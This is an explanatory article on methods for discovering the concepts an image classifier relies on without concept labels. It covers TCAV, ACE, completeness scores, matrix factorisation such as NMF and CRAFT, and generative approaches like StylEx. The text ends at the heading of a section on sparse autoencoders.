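# Finding the concepts an image classifier uses without labels: structural assumptions and generative-model search

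## What is a concept, and what does finding one without labels involve?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Most are deep neural networks, and a person cannot read the reason for a decision from the millions of learned numbers inside such a network. Concept-based explanation is the branch of explainable-AI research that describes a classifier's decisions through concepts, which are properties of images that people can recognise and name, such as stripes, pupil size or a surgical marking on skin. In older methods, a person names the property and an algorithm measures how much it matters. Between 2019 and 2021, several research groups tried to have an algorithm find the properties instead. This work does without concept labels, though the classifier itself learned from ordinary class labels such as "cat".

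A decision criterion is a property of the image that the classifier's output depends on, whether or not anybody can name it. It may be a faint regularity in the pixels that has no name. A concept such as whiskers is not a criterion if the classifier ignores it. Unsupervised concept discovery looks for concepts that are also decision criteria.

### A useful answer to "why dog?"

*Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) presents StylEx, a method of training an image generator to explain a classifier, and uses a classifier that separates cats from dogs as an example. For a picture labeled "cat", the explanation might be that enlarging the pupils lowers the probability of "cat" by 10%. For a dog, the explanation would be reversed. This kind of explanation includes a property, the direction of the change and the size of the effect. Anyone can inspect it by looking at a counterfactual image, a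 version of the photograph edited to show how larger or smaller pupils affect the classifier's output.

A useful edit changes one recognisable thing in the image and clearly changes the classifier's score. Many other edits change the label without explaining the classifier's decision. Replacing the cat with an arbitrary dog changes every feature at once. An adversarial example, a slight alteration of pixel values that makes the classifier give a wrong answer, usually changes nothing that people can interpret.

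The answer also describes the classifier, not the animals. Lang and colleagues stress that editing a picture shows what changes the classifier's output, which need not match any change in the true label. Suppose the dogs in the training photographs happened to sit in dimmer rooms and so had wide pupils. Pupil size would then be a spurious feature, one that goes with the label in the training data but is not a proper reason for it. "Large pupils" would still be the correct answer to "why dog?".

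### What a heatmap leaves out

The most widespread visual explanation is the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each part of a picture by how much it mattered to the output. Many methods compute it from a gradient, the list of derivatives that records how fast an output changes as each input changes. If $h_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$ for image $x$, the entry for the pixel at position $(a,b)$ is

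$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}}.$$

A large value means that a small change in that pixel would move the "dog" score a lot.

Suppose the heatmap for a dog highlights the eyes. The classifier could be responding to pupil size, iris colour, eyelid shape or the fur around the eye. In *Concept-based explanations*, a University of Washington lecture, Chen, Covert and Lee (2022) note that pixel-level explanations locate the important information but don't show whether colour, texture or shape made it important. Lang and colleagues add that a heatmap can mark an area where a change would affect the output without showing *how* to change it. Enlarging a pupil alters many pixels together in a pattern, which a separate number for each pixel does not describe. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also points out that a concept can run implicitly through the whole image, with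 no particular location.

A heatmap also covers only one picture. To conclude anything about dogs in general, a person has to look through many heatmaps and combine their impressions, and it is not obvious how to do that when the ears are strongly highlighted in one picture and barely highlighted in the next.

Heatmaps did badly in one controlled test even though the task depended only on location. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and trained four networks on versions in which the caption was more or less reliable. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions then showed approximately whether it had learned from the object or from the caption. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at heatmaps from two methods and rated how important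 the object and the caption were. Their ratings matched the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The study was small and tested only two methods of its day. Still, the caption sits at the bottom of the picture, apart from the object, so it should have been easier to identify from a heatmap than a concept like pupil size.

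### What counts as a concept

Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations. A layer with $m$ units therefore represents every image as a point in an $m$-dimensional activation space. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write the classifier as $f = g \circ h$, where $h$ computes the activations and $g$ turns them into a prediction. In the late layers of large image networks, images that look alike to people tend to lie close together, which is the main reason for looking for concepts there.

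In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) say that "concept" is hard to define precisely, and they give three conditions instead. *Meaningfulness* means that an example of the concept must mean something on its own, and that different people must read a similar meaning into it. A patch of striped fur meets this condition, but a single pixel does not. *Coherency* means that examples of the concept must look similar to one another and different from examples of other concepts. *Importance* means that the concept's presence must be necessary for correctly predicting images in the class.

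Meaningfulness and coherency concern people, and a researcher can check them by asking people. Importance concerns the classifier, and an important concept is also a decision criterion. Importance is the most questionable of the conditions. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate it with the object itself, which is necessary, and the background colour, which is not. That holds for a well-behaved classifier, but the background would be important to one that had learned to recognise cows by green pasture. Necessity is also a strong requirement. If either the ears or the muzzle is enough for "dog", neither is necessary, though the classifier uses both. In practice, the score Ghorbani and colleagues use to rank concepts measures a weaker property, whether a concept raises the class score. They do not claim that their list of conditions is complete.

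Other papers define concepts differently. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Schwalbe (2022) defines a concept as any notion that natural language can describe and that could serve as a label for an image or part of one. This includes whole scenes (rainy), objects and their parts, materials, textures and colours. Kůr and colleagues define a concept as any function from images to the interval $[0,1]$, with 0 for absent and 1 for present. Their definition covers almost every method in the field, but it also includes functions that nobody could name. In *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021) report that researchers have in practice used directions in activation space, prototype vectors and variables inside generative models as concepts. The StylEx paper calls concepts attributes.

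A direction or variable is only a candidate concept until people look at examples of it and recognise something. Unsupervised discovery therefore still needs human judgement, but at the end of the process rather than the beginning.

### Testing a concept that someone has named

Much of the later work either uses or reacts against TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method developed by Kim and colleagues. A person chooses a concept, such as stripes, and collects a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The method runs both sets through the image classifier, records the activations at a chosen layer $l$, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v_C^l$ is perpendicular to the separating boundary and points towards the striped side.

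Next comes a nudge. For an image $x$ with activations $f_l(x)$, the method asks how the score of class $k$ would change if the activations moved slightly in the concept's direction. That is a directional derivative, which is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations multiplied by the concept vector:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l .$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, for which this number is positive:

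$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[S_{C,k,l}(x_i) > 0\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

If the "zebra" score rises for 90 zebra pictures out of 100, the TCAV score for stripes is 0.9. TCAV ignores the size of each change, so a concept that slightly raises the "zebra" score for every picture can get a higher TCAV score than one that raises it a lot for half of them.

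Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fitting, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ from 0.5 in a t-test. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a standard image network, the test rejected a high score for "dotted" on zebras. On the caption dataset, TCAV scores closely followed the approximate truth that the heatmaps had failed to convey. Chen and colleagues list the remaining weaknesses: one direction may not capture a complex concept, sensitivity to a tiny change may not be very meaningful, and the result depends on the layer.

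The same paper tested TCAV on a classifier that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. Aneurysms had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, although they are diagnostic of a higher grade, and the classifier often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The test revealed something about the classifier's criteria for grade 1, but it depended on a medical expert who knew that aneurysms were worth testing.

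Ghorbani and colleagues base their case for automatic discovery on this dependence. The possible concepts are unlimited, each one needs a set of hand-picked examples, and people may choose the wrong ones. Someone auditing the cat-and-dog classifier would probably test ears, snouts and fur, and if ears scored high, might well stop without testing pupils. Their method, ACE, instead cuts the images of a class into segments, groups the segments that are close together in activation space, and uses TCAV only for scoring.

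Some unsupervised work on concepts builds new classifiers or describes images instead of explaining an existing classifier. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) builds a new classifier with on/off concepts inside it. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) has a vision-language model propose concepts in words, and rewards those that distinguish an image from others. This produces readable descriptions and exposed spurious cues in medical images, but another classifier may not use the concepts that describe an image well. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists ambiguous interpretation and spuriously learned concepts among the chief weaknesses of classifiers with built-in unsupervised concepts. Ambiguity is just as much a problem for methods that explain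 a finished classifier.

### Generators and latent spaces

TCAV moves a point in activation space without producing the corresponding image. Generative models can show a change as an image. A generator turns a vector of numbers into an image, and the space of those vectors is its latent space. Moving along the right line in that space makes the pupils in the image grow.

The simplest relative of these models is the autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an input into a vector and a decoder rebuilds the input from it. Kůr and colleagues show that many discovery methods amount to autoencoders for activations, in which the encoder maps activations to concept values and the decoder maps them back. The contributions such a method assigns to its concepts describe the classifier's score on the rebuilt activations. This score can differ from the score on the real activations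 because rebuilding is rarely perfect.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds probability, so that a person can also draw new images from it. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, present it as a way of learning the generating model and the matching encoder together. The model assumes that a latent vector $z$ comes from a simple prior distribution $p(z)$, usually a normal distribution with independent coordinates, and that the decoder $p(x \mid z)$ produces the image. Training minimises

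$$-\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big],$$

where $q(z \mid x)$ is the encoder. The expectation penalises bad reconstruction. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, keeps the encoder's vectors near the prior.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns from a contest. In Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues' *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), a generator $G$ turns random vectors into images while a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real:

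$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. In theory, training ends when the generated images match the data distribution and the discriminator gives every image a probability of ½ of being real. A plain GAN has no encoder, so it can't map an existing photograph to a latent vector. A method that uses a GAN to explain photographs has to add a way to do this.

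StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN that Karras, Laine and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019). StyleGAN2 passes the random vector $z$ through several layers to get an intermediate vector $w$ of 512 numbers. Each generator layer then converts $w$ into its own style coordinates, which control the strength of the layer's individual channels. A model for 1024 × 1024 images has 9,088 of these StyleSpace coordinates.

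StyleSpace is attractive because it suffers less from entanglement, where one coordinate changes several concepts at once. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) generated faces, labelled them with classifiers for attributes such as grey hair and smiling, and measured on a scale from 0 to 1 how far each coordinate captured at most one attribute. The original vector $z$ scored 0.31, $w$ scored 0.54 and StyleSpace scored 0.75. StyleSpace is clearly better, but still some way from one coordinate per concept. The measurement covers only 31 attributes for which classifiers existed, and only faces, where the separation works best according to Chen and colleagues.

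### Two meanings of "black box"

People call a classifier a black box in two senses, which have different practical consequences. Lang and colleagues mean that its decisions are opaque, so a person may be able to see every number in the network and still not understand it. The other sense is that the network's internals are inaccessible. For example, an outside auditor of a commercial service may have query-only access, which means they can submit images and read outputs but can't see activations or gradients.

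A paper's title does not always show which sense of "black-box" it uses. For example, *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) requires the gradient of each class probability with respect to the input image, which an ordinary query does not return.

| Method | What it needs from the classifier | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient heatmap | Gradient of the class score with respect to pixels | One image |
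| TCAV | Activations at a layer, and gradients with respect to them | Examples of each concept, random images, images of the class |
| ACE | Activations to group segments, gradients for the TCAV score | Images of the class |
| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | Class probabilities and input gradients | Images without concept labels |
| StylEx, training | Class outputs, and gradients that carry a classifier loss back to the generator | Images without concept labels |
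| StylEx, search | Class outputs only | Images and the trained generator |

ACE needs the classifier's activations but not necessarily its gradients, since Ghorbani and colleagues allow any importance score in place of TCAV. StylEx needs gradients only during training, when a loss compares the classifier's output on each generated image with its output on the original. That loss can improve the generator only if gradients flow back through the classifier. The later search just edits images and measures how the classifier's output changes, but it needs graded scores, so a service that returned only the label "dog" would not be enough.

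### Two kinds of method, and a blurred line

One kind of method starts with a structural assumption, which restricts the form a concept can take before the search begins. ACE assumes that a concept is a kind of image segment, while TCAV's successors often assume that it is a direction in activation space. The other kind trains a generator and searches its latent space for changes that affect the classifier's output. The form of these changes depends on what the generator has learned.

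The division is useful, although several methods belong to both groups. Tran and colleagues require each concept to be an on/off switch, so that an explanation reads "this is an E because it has a middle stroke and no right stroke". They put these switches inside a VAE, which is a generative model. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also train a VAE, and decide beforehand that some of its latent variables must influence the classifier while the rest need not.

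StylEx makes a structural assumption, that each StyleSpace coordinate controls one concept, even though it seems to be the purest case of open-ended search. Measurements by Wu and colleagues make this assumption plausible for faces but don't guarantee it for any particular coordinate. If pupil size and ear shape share a coordinate in the cat-and-dog generator, the search will return them as a single item, and the edited pictures will show both changing together.

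## What do methods find when they treat concepts as clusters or directions in a classifier's activations?

ACE assumes that images that look alike lie close together in activation space, so a concept may show up as a cluster of points. Most of its successors look for directions instead, which lets them describe one image as containing several concepts in different amounts.

### How ACE builds a concept

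Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. They picked 100 classes at random and took 50 training images from each.

ACE first splits each image into segments with SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels. It does this three times per image, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch whole objects, parts such as wheels, and textures. That makes 145 segments per image and 7,250 per class. This step assumes that a concept occupies a patch of the image. SLIC doesn't recognise objects, so some segments will contain half a wheel and some road. Networks that segment by meaning would make fewer such mistakes, but they are slower and most can't work at several resolutions.

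Inception-V3 accepts images of a single size, so ACE enlarges each segment to that size without preserving its proportions, and pads it with the grey that corresponds to zero in the network's input. This assumes the network responds to a stretched wheel on grey much as it responds to a wheel on a van. Ghorbani and colleagues say ACE works best with classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and proportion.

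Next, ACE runs every segment through the network and records the activations at a late layer called "mixed_8". It measures how different two segments look by the Euclidean distance between their activation vectors, assuming that segments whose activations are close together also look similar to people. "Mixed_8" gave the best compromise between earlier layers, which are better at matching textures and colours, and later layers, which are better at matching objects.

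The k-means algorithm then sorts the segments into 25 clusters. It starts with 25 centres, assigns each segment to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its segments, then repeats the last two steps. Every segment therefore belongs to exactly one concept, even if it contains both a police logo and a window.

ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre. It also drops a whole cluster unless its segments come from more than half of the images, come from more than a quarter of the images and exceed the total number of images, or number more than twice the total number of images. (The sizes must refer to clusters before trimming, since 40 segments can't outnumber 50 images.) The assumption is that a concept belonging to the class is common in the class. These rules remove a patch of grass that appears in one police-van photograph, but they would also remove a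 ruler that appears in three of 50 skin photographs, even if the classifier relied on the ruler whenever it was there.

Finally, ACE uses the surviving segments in place of the examples a person would have collected for TCAV, and ranks the concepts by their TCAV scores. This ranking assumes a small step in one direction is enough to show whether a concept matters.

### What ACE found in Inception-V3

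Two experiments with 30 participants tested whether the clusters make sense to people. In one, participants had to pick the image that didn't belong from a set of six. They answered 99% of the 15 questions on ACE's concepts correctly, and 97% of the 15 questions on hand-labelled concepts. Both scores are too close to the maximum to rank the two sources reliably, but they show that the segments within each ACE concept look alike.

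In the other experiment, participants chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time. They also described it in one word, and on average 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". So people can see that a cluster has a theme, but they agree less on what it is. An auditor who writes "face" in a report may be describing something narrower than the cluster contains.

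To test how important the concepts were to the classifier, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 validation images and added or removed concepts in order of their TCAV scores. Adding only the top five concepts restored about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing those five made the classifier misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Removing five concepts may cut out most of the object, so they also plotted the effect of removing concepts in random and in reverse order.

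Many of the important concepts were unsurprising. The lettering on a police van was important, for example, but the asphalt under the van was not. For basketball, however, the method ranked the players' jerseys first, ahead of the ball, without anyone having to suspect beforehand that they mattered. In a check of 50 training images, 48 contained a jersey, so the classifier had probably learned a correlation in the data.

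They also tested whether the network could recognize a class from its concepts without the structure of the object. For each class, they made 100 images by placing examples of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly in 20 classes, including zebra, and more than 40% in over half of the classes. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Patches of zebra skin in any arrangement are apparently enough for the network to predict "zebra". In the classes with low scores, either the arrangement matters or ACE missed something the network uses, and the experiment doesn't show which.

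Ghorbani and colleagues report that some clusters made no sense to people, although none of these ranked in the top five for any of the 100 classes. Other clusters were duplicates. Wavy, calm and shiny sea surfaces came out as three concepts with similarly high scores. The network may represent the three surfaces differently, or k-means may have split one concept into three.

### Does a set of concepts account for the predictions?

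A class may have ten concepts with high TCAV scores that together leave most of the decision unexplained. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes scoring the whole set. As before, the classifier is $f = g \circ h$, with activations $h(x)$. Each concept is a unit vector $c_j$ in activation space. For each patch of an image, the method takes the inner product of the patch's activations with each $c_j$ and sets it to zero if it falls below a threshold. The rescaled values form the concept scores $v_C(x)$.

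The test throws away everything except the concept scores and tries to get the classifier's accuracy back. A small network $r$ translates the scores into activations, and the unchanged upper part $g$ makes a prediction from them. The completeness of the set $C$ is

$$\eta(C) = \frac{\sup_r P\big[y = \arg\max_k g_k(r(v_C(x)))\big] - a}{P\big[y = \arg\max_k f_k(x)\big] - a},$$

where $y$ is the true label and $a$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The supremum means that $r$ should be the best available translator. In practice it is a trained network with 500 hidden units. If a classifier of 50 classes is right 90% of the time and the concept scores allow 68%, then completeness is $(0.68 - 0.02)/(0.90 - 0.02) = 0.75$.

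High completeness shows that the concept scores contain enough information for the task, and keeping $g$ fixed ties the result to the classifier to some extent, but neither shows that the classifier uses the information in that form. Even with a score of 1, predictions made from the concepts could be wrong on different images than the classifier's, because the formula only compares accuracies on the true labels. A flexible $r$ may also extract the answer from weak signals in the concept scores. Yeh and colleagues add that if completeness is high and the concepts make no sense to people, the network may be relying on properties that are hard to explain.

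Their method doesn't just score concepts that another algorithm has found. It learns the vectors $c_j$ and the translator $r$ together, maximising the log-probability of the correct label plus a term for readability:

$$R = \frac{\lambda_1}{mK}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{x \in T_k} \langle h(x), c_k\rangle \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j \neq k}\langle c_j, c_k\rangle .$$

Here $m$ is the number of concepts and $T_k$ contains the $K$ patches closest to concept $k$. The first sum rewards a concept for being close to the patches in $T_k$, which should look alike, and the second penalises concepts that resemble one another.

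Completeness belongs to the set, so dividing it among the concepts takes a further rule. ConceptSHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how much a concept adds over all the orders in which one could build up the set:

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{(m - |S| - 1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\big].$$

Suppose stripes alone give a completeness of 0.5, a mane alone gives 0.3, and both together give 0.9. Stripes add 0.5 if they come first and 0.6 if they come after the mane, so their share is the average, 0.55. The mane adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes after the stripes, so its share is 0.35. The shares add up to 0.9, the completeness of both together. These shares are Shapley values. The Shapley value is the only rule that makes the shares add up to the total, gives interchangeable concepts equal shares, gives nothing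 to a concept that never adds anything, and adds each concept's shares when two completeness scores are added.

The difference from TCAV is greatest when concepts matter only in combination. Yeh and colleagues give the example of exclusive-or, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. Knowing only one concept is no better than guessing, so its completeness alone is 0. Both together have a completeness of 1, so each gets a share of 0.5. TCAV would probably reject both, because increasing one concept raises the output half the time and lowers it the other half, which gives a TCAV score of 0.5.

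Yeh and colleagues tested the completeness-based method on artificial pictures containing up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which affected the labels. Twenty people looked at the image patches nearest to each discovered concept and named the shape the patches shared. They identified all five relevant shapes with the completeness-based method, compared with an average of 3.9 with principal component analysis, 3.75 with k-means and 3.0 with a version of ACE that used square patches. Only eight people judged each method, and the test suits the completeness-based method because the labels depended on separate, countable shapes.

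On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the method found 53 concepts after near-duplicates were removed. One was grass texture, which was important for "squirrel", "rabbit" and "bobcat". ACE handles one class at a time, so it would have to discover grass separately for each animal. The shared concept makes it easier to see that the classifier uses habitat as evidence for several animals.

### One matrix, several sets of concepts

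In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) pointed out that clustering loses information and that ACE gives no way to measure how much. They replaced clustering with a factorisation that can be run backwards. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) then showed that ACE and its successors all solve the same problem under different restrictions.

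Put the activations of $n$ image pieces into a matrix $A$, with one row per piece and one column per unit of the layer. The aim is to find matrices $U$ and $V$ that make

$$\|A - UV^{\top}\|_F^2$$

as small as possible, where the expression is the sum of squared differences between the entries. Each row of $V^{\top}$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amounts of the concepts in one image piece. Statisticians call this dictionary learning, with $V$ as the dictionary. Without restrictions, endless pairs $U, V$ fit equally well, and each method picks one by imposing a structural assumption.

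A small example shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose a layer has three units, and three crops show zebra stripes, grass, and a striped leg in the grass:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in $U$ and $V$, so concepts can only add to one another. The third row is half the sum of the other two, which suggests using the top two rows, divided by 2, as the concepts:

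$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The concepts are stripes and grass, and the third crop contains one unit of each. With two concepts, the zeros in $A$ make this the only non-negative solution, up to changes of order and scale, though this is seldom true of real activations.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) requires the concepts to be at right angles to each other and allows negative numbers. Leaving aside the scaling of the vectors to length 1, it gives

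$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This also reproduces $A$ exactly. But the first concept is now a mixture that all three crops contain equally, and the second is "stripes rather than grass", which is positive for one crop and negative for another. Principal component analysis (PCA) is SVD after subtracting the average row. Here the average is $(1, 2, 1)$, so subtracting it leaves only the contrast between stripes and grass.

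K-means allows a single 1 in each row of $U$ and zeros elsewhere. The third crop is equally far from the other two, so the algorithm has to put it with one of them arbitrarily. If it goes with the stripes, the result is

$$A \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 2 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the grass in the third crop has disappeared from the explanation.

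Now suppose the classifier computes its "zebra" score from this layer with the weights $w = (2, 1, -1)$. The three crops score 6, 0 and 3. With the NMF concepts, each unit of stripes adds 3 to the score and each unit of grass adds 0. With the SVD concepts, each unit of either adds 3, and the grass crop scores 0 because its two concepts contribute 3 and $-3$. Both accounts reproduce every score, so we can't choose between them by checking agreement with the classifier's output. But only the NMF account suggests that the classifier responds to stripes and not to grass, and we prefer it because we assume that concepts are parts that add up.

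Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on the penultimate layers of three networks, using ten ImageNet classes. The numbers below are for ResNet50, a standard image network. The error is relative to the activations, and the last column gives the share of entries in $U$ that are zero.

| Restriction | Method | What a concept is | Error | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single 1 in each row of $U$ | K-means, as in ACE | The centre of a cluster | 0.66 | 95% |
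| Concepts at right angles | PCA, SVD | An axis of variation, with two opposite ends | 0.54 | 0% |
| No negative numbers | NMF, as in ICE and CRAFT | A part that adds to other parts | 0.57 | 44% |

PCA has the smallest error, as theory predicts, and NMF comes close while using fewer concepts for each image. All three errors are large. Even PCA fails to reproduce a good part of the activations, so an explanation built from these concepts cannot account for that part.

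PCA may also miss concepts that every image of a class shares, because it finds directions along which activations vary. If every dog picture shows a dog's head, the head contributes nothing to the variation, even though it may be the most important concept for explaining why the classifier chose "dog".

### Faithful concepts and readable concepts

Zhang and colleagues' method, ICE, works on the feature map of a convolutional network, a grid with a vector of activations for each region of the image. Each grid position of each image becomes a row of $A$. Many networks average the last feature map over positions and then apply a single linear layer. The class score is then a sum in which each concept contributes its average amount times a fixed weight. A separate term covers what the factorisation failed to reproduce, so the user can see how much of the score the concepts leave out.

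The study measured fidelity by replacing ResNet50's activations with their reconstructions and checking whether the predictions stayed the same. It tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes and a dataset of 200 bird species, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA was the most faithful, followed closely by NMF, and k-means was the least faithful. With 30 or more concepts, a classifier running on the NMF or PCA reconstructions lost 2–5% in accuracy.

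The ranking changed when people had to understand the concepts. The 157 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose which of five sets of example images showed the same concept. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
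| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three cases, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The groups were small, and the authors excluded anyone who scored below 20%. More worryingly, people on the ResNet50 ImageNet task were equally confident with PCA and NMF (78%), although they were right about half as often with PCA. Asking users whether an explanation makes sense to them would not have revealed this.

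The most faithful method was thus the hardest for people to interpret, because it chooses the directions that summarise the activations most efficiently, whether or not people have words for them. NMF is slightly less accurate, but people can match its concepts to images, which is why later work mostly adopted it.

### CRAFT: splitting concepts and measuring their importance

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, also use NMF, but change its input and the steps that follow. They select the images that the classifier assigns to a class, including its mistakes, because they want to understand the classifier, not the labels. They take rectangular crops of these images instead of ACE's segments. Many networks are trained on crops, so this should avoid the artefacts that grey padding around segments may cause. Each crop is run through the network and its activations are averaged over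 positions, which removes information about where in the crop something appeared.

No known algorithm solves every NMF problem both exactly and quickly, so CRAFT alternates between two steps. It finds the best non-negative $U$ with $V$ fixed, then improves $V$ with $U$ fixed. Each step is an easy problem, but the procedure may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. For a new image, CRAFT keeps the dictionary fixed and computes only the amounts.

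Some of the extracted concepts are hard to interpret. According to Fel and colleagues, this happens because a classifier has to separate the classes by its final layer, so it gradually merges its representations of different images of the same class, along with their concepts. CRAFT therefore takes the 10% of crops in which a confusing concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. This can split a broad "parachute" concept into several sub-concepts, and the process can be repeated.

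People found the sub-concepts a little easier to understand. Participants looked at five crops and picked the odd one out, which came from a different concept of the same class. Among 37 laypeople, accuracy rose from 61% for concepts to 67% for sub-concepts. Among 36 machine-learning experts, it rose from 70% to 75%, which could be chance. When asked whether a crop fitted better with the sub-concept or the broader concept, both groups chose the sub-concept about three times out of four. The odd-one-out accuracies are far below ACE's 99%, but the tasks differed, and intruders from the same class are probably harder to spot.

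To measure importance, CRAFT weakens the concepts at random and watches the output. It multiplies the amount of each concept $i$ by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and computes the class score $Y$. The total Sobol index of the concept is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The numerator measures how much $Y$ varies when only $M_i$ changes and the other multipliers $M_{\sim i}$ stay fixed, averaged over many settings of the others. Dividing by the total variance puts this average on a scale from 0 to 1.

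The total Sobol index detects interactions that TCAV misses. In a smooth version of exclusive-or, $Y = M_1 + M_2 - 2M_1M_2$, the derivative with respect to $M_1$ is $1 - 2M_2$, which is positive half of the time, so TCAV detects no effect. The total Sobol index is 1 for both concepts, because all of the variation comes from their interaction, which the index counts fully for each concept. The indices can therefore add up to more than 1, whereas the ConceptSHAP shares here are 0.5 each. Because variance has no sign, the Sobol index does not distinguish a concept that strongly lowers the class score from one that raises it equally.

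In tests on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in the order of their Sobol indices made the class score fall faster than removing them in the order of their TCAV scores. Both rankings used the same concepts, so the test shows that Sobol indices rank concepts better but gives little evidence about whether the concepts were the right ones.

The advantage is largely limited to earlier layers. In the penultimate layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so concept $i$ contributes exactly its amount times $v_i \cdot w$, as in the zebra example. Fel and colleagues (2023) prove that, for this layer, several simple methods give the best possible order for adding and removing concepts. One of them, occlusion, sets a concept to zero and records the change in the score.

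CRAFT can produce plausible explanations of individual mistakes. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", and a heatmap didn't explain why. The two most influential concepts CRAFT found were "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear when shovelling snow. The authors named these concepts by looking at example crops, and someone else might have called the second one "padded white fabric".

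More recent experiments cast doubt on how well plain NMF isolates what a prediction depends on. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) compares it with a version that uses a model connecting images with language to fix the amounts of the concepts beforehand, then learns only the directions. On ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes, both versions preserved the classifier's predictions perfectly. But on a test that removes the concepts judged important, where higher scores are better, plain NMF scored 0.507 and the language-based version 0.902. Preserving predictions therefore doesn't seem to guarantee finding the concepts they depend on. The gap isn't equally large everywhere, since CRAFT, which uses NMF, scored 0.850 on a similar test with photographs of the retina. The language-based version is also less suited to discovering new concepts, because tying concepts to language beforehand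 favours properties that already have names.

The number of concepts can also affect how faithful an explanation is. *FACE* (2025), which adds a penalty to NMF, reports that scores for adding and removing concepts improved sharply between 5 and 25 concepts on ImageNet and then levelled off. An auditor who asks for only five concepts to keep the explanation readable may get a noticeably less faithful one.

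### Sparse autoencoders

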